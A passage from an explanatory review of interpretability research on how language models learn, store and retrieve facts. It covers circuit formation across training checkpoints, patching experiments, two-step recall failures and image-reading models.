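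People who appeared only once were the hardest to learn. A circuit identified using rarely mentioned people worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as one identified using the frequent group. The model therefore had the connections needed for recall but lacked enough information about the rare individuals.

### Deeper layers change first

During the formation phase, the circuits shifted towards the middle and deeper layers. The share of "mover" heads in those layers, which draw mainly on the subject's tokens, rose from almost zero. "Relation" heads, which draw mainly on words such as "works for", became less common. After the turning point, these proportions held steady while accuracy climbed. Ou and colleagues conclude that deeper layers first learn to extract an attribute, and that lower layers then learn to enrich the representation of each person. In Geva and colleagues' account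 of recall, enrichment is the first step and extraction the last, so the model learns them in reverse order.

The evidence for the first half is better than for the second. Nobody patched the lower layers before and after the turning point to check whether they were responsible for the later gains. Under the logit lens, the right attribute began to appear in the middle and later layers around the turning point, but better extraction could produce that result as easily as richer information about the person.

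It is also odd that pretrained models start with almost no mover heads, since they can already recall facts about real people. This may be because a head counts as a mover only if the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the relation's tokens to the scores for the attributes in the test. Before training, an invented name has nothing to contribute. Some of the "new" mover heads may therefore have worked the same way before training, but met the definition only once the model had learned facts about the invented names.

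Still, two very different methods both suggest that attention learns to find the information before the model stores much of it. This could also explain a result from ordinary training. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Chang and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into the training text of a large model and found that it learned a little at each exposure and then gradually forgot, with no sudden emergence. A large model part-way through training probably already has its recall circuits, so it doesn't go through a plateau before learning new facts.

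### Circuits that keep their method and change their parts

Kumon and Yanaka followed one grammatical mechanism through Pythia's checkpoints. Two years earlier, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuits for four tasks across 300 billion tokens of training, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were the names task with John and Mary, choosing a later year than one in the prompt, subject–verb agreement, and matching a pronoun to a name ("So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he"). Tigges and colleagues found the circuits with the same edge scores that Ou and colleagues later used. They also tested the important connections in the names task with path patching, so this part of the evidence is causal.

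Models of very different sizes learned each task after training on a similar amount of text. Name mover heads, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. The heads responsible for a task sometimes changed later in training, but performance hardly did. In Pythia 160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Another head, which made the next item in a sequence more likely (such as "12" after "11"), lost this function late in training just as a head in layer 11 gained it.

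The team then checked whether the method had changed along with the heads. For each step of the names circuit, they measured how much of the possible effect passed through the expected type of head. Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly stable, mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the final answer. The method therefore stayed the same while the heads changed, at least in this task. This suggests that a description of the steps may apply to many checkpoints, even where a claim about what a particular head does may apply to only one.

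The names task tests copying more than stored knowledge. The pronoun task depends on learned associations between names and gender. Its circuit was less stable, and the parts in it could change substantially even late in training. Some of this change may come from the automated search, which can return different circuits for the same model.

### Tracking facts without patching

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tracked real facts through 40 checkpoints of OLMo 7B and its final version. The facts covered ten relations, including capitals, company headquarters, chief executives and film directors. The model first answered 80% of the questions about places and similar categories correctly at step 25,000, but didn't reach that level for people's names until step 70,000. The researchers suggest that names took longer because there are many more prominent people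 than prominent places to choose between.

The researchers traced each prediction backwards through the model and kept the parts whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They did not use patching because it would have taken too much compute across 40 checkpoints of a model this size. Tracing describes how the parts' contributions add up to a prediction in one run, but it does not show that the prediction would change if a part took a different value.

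By this measure, the number of active attention heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Heads that contributed only to particular answers were the least stable, with an overlap of only 0.2 between step 200,000 and the final model at step 651,581. MLP layers mostly kept a general role throughout.

An MLP layer could acquire thousands of facts without changing its category, so this result doesn't show that facts move among the heads while the MLP layers stay the same. The model has only 32 MLP layers, each with thousands of inner units, and a component that large is likely to contribute to almost every prediction. Hakimi and colleagues mention this limitation, and also that they used a much higher threshold for MLP layers than for heads.

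### Changing the training text

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as which is larger, France or Brazil. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears about three times as often in the training text of OLMo 2. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression to predict the model's choice from how often each name had appeared in its training text so far, which name came first in the question, and the true values. They measured how much worse the prediction was without each factor.

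In small models with 163 million parameters, the best predictor was at first frequency, then position, and finally the true values. OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters followed the same order, though not every phase appeared in every task. Because larger countries tend to appear more often in the text, a model that just picks the more common name will get many questions right before it has learned any countries' areas.

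The regression is correlational and does not show what happens inside the network. But Chan and colleagues also changed the training text, which provides a kind of causal evidence that patching can't. When they made the countries appear about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. When example comparisons made up 0.01% of the text or less, the small models never got past choosing by position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went straight from choosing by frequency to choosing correctly.

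### Right answers before the mechanism

A model can also answer accurately before it develops the mechanism that researchers expect to find behind the answer. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* examines this in models trained from scratch on artificial puzzles, so it complements the checkpoint studies but does not show ordinary training. In the pairing puzzle, also used in its patching experiment, the right answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The actual puzzles pair arbitrary tokens in new ways each time, so stored associations can't help.

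A model could solve this by binding, which means giving both members of a pair the same internal label. To test for such labels, the researchers took the hidden state at the final "Bob", subtracted the average hidden state for items from the second pair, and added the average for items from the first. If the model uses the labels, it should now answer "friendly". The flip rate is the share of answers that switch this way. Like patching, this is a causal test, but it inserts an average difference rather than a value from a single run.

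The flip rate was 100% with a large vocabulary but 23% with only five tokens. It was 44% when each token in training could serve only as a name or only as a description. More varied training text thus favoured the general mechanism. A plain MLP network also reached 100%, so attention was not necessary.

The timing is clearest in a related puzzle, where one example shows whether the last token should repeat the first or the second. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer model was already accurate when its flip rate was still 0%. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps, so judging by accuracy alone would have dated the mechanism far too early. With 500 tokens or more, accuracy and flip rate rose together. A two-layer model trained on the 50-token version had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate, perhaps because it was too small to use the simpler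 statistical solution. A low flip rate shows only that the expected label has no such effect, not how the model reaches its answers.

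## Facts a model has learned but fails to produce

A model can learn a fact and still answer wrongly when someone asks for it. This is the reverse of what happened with the puzzle models, which gave right answers before they had the expected mechanism.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) estimated how often this occurs, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original text up to where the fact appeared. It counted as known if the model could answer four questions about it without that text, two of which asked for the subject instead of the object. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of 2025, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but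 could not recall directly.

Some of these "encoded" facts may be good guesses from clues in the original text, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess. Any prompt that gives the model more help has this weakness. Patching doesn't change the prompt, so it can test whether the model had already encoded the fact.

### One fact, several ways of asking

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M on invented pairs of countries and capitals, in two stages:

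1. Both copies read 1,000 facts. One copy saw them only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). The other saw them in five forms, including "Capital of A: B.", a question with its answer, and an instruction to name the capital.
2. Both copies then read the same text about 1,000 new facts. This text contained only statements, and each fact appeared about eleven times.

Since the second stage was identical, any difference in how the copies recall the new facts must come from the first stage. The table shows how often each copy produced the right capital for 300 of the new facts, averaged over eight training runs.

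| Prompt | Copy trained on statements | Copy trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The first copy had learned the facts about as well as the other copy, since the two gave the right capital similar probabilities after a statement. But its score on the list prompt, "- Capital of X:", stayed at zero even with four times as much second-stage training. A researcher who tested it only with that prompt would wrongly conclude that it had learned none of the facts.

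The five-form copy learned something fairly narrow. The list prompt differs only by a dash from "Capital of A:", which this copy had seen. The last two prompts in the table share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any first-stage form, and the extra forms helped much less on them. What the copy learned also had little to do with capitals. A first stage about currencies raised the score on the list prompt from zero to 90.0%, and one that paired every country with the wrong capital raised it to 63.9%.

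The gap was just as wide in Llama 3.2 1B (4.8% against 99.7%). In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the copy trained on statements already scored 60.3% on the list prompt, so the size of the effect depends on what a model learned in its earlier training.

### Swapping the state before the answer

Jang and colleagues then patched the copy trained on statements. They ran it on "The capital of X is", saved the hidden state at the last token, and inserted that state at the colon of "- Capital of X:". When the state entered at layer 4 of 24, accuracy rose from 0.0% to 96.3%. Patching in the opposite direction lowered accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%.

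They repeated the patch with states from other prompts:

| Source of the state | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| The same prompt about a different country | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| The currency of X is | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| The population of X is | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| The weather today is | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| A random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.0% |

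Patching the country's last token instead of the colon had no effect at any tested layer, so the failure did not come from how the model represented the country.

The most important test here uses a patched-in state from a different country. The model nearly always gives the capital of X, which appears in neither prompt and so must come from the weights. If the state carried an answer, the model would give the other country's capital.

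The state evidently carries something about how to answer, though in the early layers this is mostly the word "is". Ending the list prompt with "is" instead of a colon gives 94.8%, and patching before the first layer is equivalent to making that change. At layer 4, a state from a sentence about the weather restores most of the answers. By layer 6, that state restores almost none, while states from prompts that name a country still work. By then the state seems to hold something closer to a request for a property of a named thing. The word "Capital" in the prompt still determines which property, which would explain why a state from a question about currency doesn't produce a currency.

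Much of the effect lies along one direction. The researchers subtracted the state after "The value of X:" from the state after "The value of X is", and added the difference at the colon of the list prompt. Accuracy on capitals rose from 0.0% to 92.1%, and a direction from the birth-year experiment raised it almost as much, to 91.0%. On birth years, the two directions scored 96.9% and 97.1%. Some transfer is to be expected, because both directions come from the same neutral wording with different names in it.

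### Shifting the state only during training

The same state also affects learning. In another experiment, the copy trained on statements received the usual second-stage sentences, but the researchers added a vector to its hidden state just before each capital. For each line, they randomly chose either a zero vector or one that moved the state towards the one a list, key-value or question prompt would produce. They calculated these vectors from first-stage facts. After training, they stopped adding vectors and tested the model on "The capital of X:", a form they had not used to calculate them.

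| Model and facts | No shift | Random shift | Targeted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, capitals | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, capitals | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, capitals | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |
| Pythia-410M, birth years | 24.6% | 44.5% | 98.3% |

Random shifts help too, especially in Qwen, so some of the benefit comes from variation alone. The test also resembled the training, because the list, key-value and question prompts all end in a colon, as the test prompt does. The model may have learned little more than to answer after a colon as it does after "is". Even so, the training sentences were the same in every condition, so the state in which a model learns a fact affects which prompts can later retrieve it. For comparison, rewriting 5% of the new facts in the five forms raised accuracy on the remaining facts to 71.8% in Pythia-410M.

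### Supplying an answer or releasing it

When a patch turns a wrong answer into a right one, it may have helped the model produce a fact it had already learned, or it may have copied the answer from the other run. Patching in a random vector of the same length can rule out that any disturbance would have the same effect, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations. Distinguishing between them requires patching in a state from a run with a different answer.

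*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) applies this control to tasks in which the model infers an abstract rule from examples. The patch comes from a run that follows the same rule with different tokens, so any remaining rescue must come from information that does not depend on the specific tokens. The paper also patches an equal number of randomly chosen attention heads from outside the circuit.

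Hints in a prompt raise the same problem. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026) gave 16 models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors. Some of the corrected answers may be guesses, though, just as someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris after being told that it starts with "P".

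The researchers therefore paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They matched the two tokens for the probability the model had given them, and used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is evidence of some hidden knowledge, but the modest margin suggests that much of the models' confidence came from being given a first token.

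### Moving a late state to an earlier layer

Haiku could name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas, but many models fail at such two-step questions even when they know both facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens had barely developed the ability to answer them without writing out the intermediate step.

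Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" in Llama and Pythia models. They selected cases where the model could name John Lennon as the performer and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, but failed the combined question. Their hypothesis was that the model identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that could have supplied facts about him. They tested it with back-patching:

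1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state of one token at a later layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, and insert that state at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue, so that the state passes through the layers in between a second time.

Back-patching at the end of "Imagine" corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. At the last token of the prompt, it corrected 36% to 62%.

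The patch adds no outside information, because the patched state comes from the model's own failed attempt. However, Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each pair had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right answer by luck, 39% of questions would count as rescued. Real attempts are far from independent, and the successes cluster in particular layers, which luck would not explain. But the rates are upper limits on what back-patching could achieve, and the researchers say it is not a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows beforehand which pair will work.

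*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) shows how much a random baseline can matter when researchers try many patches. It took hidden states from runs in which a model wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, and patched them into runs without the reasoning. For almost every problem, at least one patch produced the right answer. When random vectors of the same length replaced the hidden states in the successful patches, 20.7% still produced the right answer. The other successes depend on what the states contain, but that could include an answer the model had already worked out in writing.

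Other experiments support the idea that the order of the layers is the obstacle. The earlier *Patchscopes* (2024) moved states between layers in a 13-billion-parameter model and found that inserting them into layers 6 to 16 worked best, though it had only 46 usable questions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts. The model always failed two-step questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own.

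Patching suggested that the lower layers did not cause the failure. On two-step questions from the training set, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state for the intermediate entity with one from a different fact about the same entity, and late in training the model still answered correctly. Random noise in the same place lowered accuracy. To make sure the answer was not already present elsewhere, they also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer. They conclude that the upper layers had learned only to output answers that lower layers had already retrieved. When they trained a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers twice, it could answer every type of two-step question.

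### Supplying only the intermediate step

A patch can also supply one step of an answer and leave the model to provide the next. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) taught models a new fact, such as that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and then asked who the head of state of that person's country is. The models stated the new fact 97% to 100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-step questions.

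Shi took the model's hidden state for "Japan" from the sentence "This is about Japan" and inserted it where the question refers to the person's country. This gave the model the country, but it still had to recall the head of state. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on fill-in prompts rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting the hidden state for the old country or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%.

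This helps to explain why edited facts often fail to carry over to related questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the layer 24 state (of 28 layers) at the reference to the person's country was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions. The model had learned to output "Japan" without representing the person's country as Japan at the point where the second step uses it. Adding a training term that pulls this state towards the model's own representation of Japan raised accuracy on the two-step questions from 30% to 71%. The unedited model scored 54% on the same chains with their original facts.

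The order of the steps may be less strict than these accounts imply. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded hidden states from questions with up to four steps. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-step question became readable at the last token around layer 4, before the first intermediate entity became readable at the subject around layer 6. They propose that models recall many related facts early and select among them later, and that back-patching works by restoring some of this early recall. They did not find the reversal in two-step questions, so the simpler account may still hold there. In both accounts the recovered answer comes from the model's weights, but they differ on why the first attempt failed.

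### Recognizing a picture too late

Models that read images have a similar two-step problem, because they must recognize what a picture shows before they can recall facts about it. Developers often build such a model by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, called its backbone. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 image-reading models with their text counterparts. Each text model received the name of a thing, such as the Perito Moreno Glacier, and each image-reading model received a picture of it. The comparison included only pictures whose subject the image-reading model could name correctly.

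Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures than with text. The largest losses were in the LLaVA family, which uses relatively little image training. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its backbone, and LLaVA-MORE answered 23%, compared with 41%. Gemma 3 12B, whose training included images from the start, scored 40% with both pictures and text.

The researchers used a fast approximation to patching to find the layers that mattered. In the text models, they found the two usual sites of recall, early layers at the name and later layers at the end of the prompt. The three LLaVA models they examined had only the later site. Using probes, the researchers could identify the pictured object only from the middle to late layers of these models, whereas in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL they could identify it from the start. This difference may explain why the LLaVA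 models lacked the early site.

To test whether the early site was the missing part, Venhoff and colleagues ran the backbone on the written name, saved its early MLP outputs, and inserted them into the LLaVA model. They used 100 questions per model that the backbone answered correctly and the image model did not. On average, inserting the outputs recovered 35% of these answers. Inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%, and back-patching the image model's own states recovered 13%.

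These controls show that the position matters, but they do not rule out that the patch supplied the answer. Early MLP layers in a text model add learned facts about a subject, so their outputs for the glacier may already include Argentina. The researchers also chose the position by estimating where the patch would shift the model most strongly towards the backbone's answer. This concern is limited by the order of the backbone's prompt, which gave the name before the question, so the saved outputs could not have been tailored to the question. A stricter test would insert only a state that identifies the glacier, before the early MLP layers, and leave the image model's own layers to recall the country.

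Asking the models to describe the picture and reason before answering comes close to that test, because any name a model writes then passes through its early layers as text. With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37%, while its backbone gained only one point, from 44% to 45%. Pixtral 12B, another model with an added image encoder, rose from 36% to 48%, above its backbone's 45%. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve, which the researchers attribute partly to less structured responses. For the models that improved, this is better evidence of hidden knowledge than the patch, because the prompt used nothing from the backbone's run.
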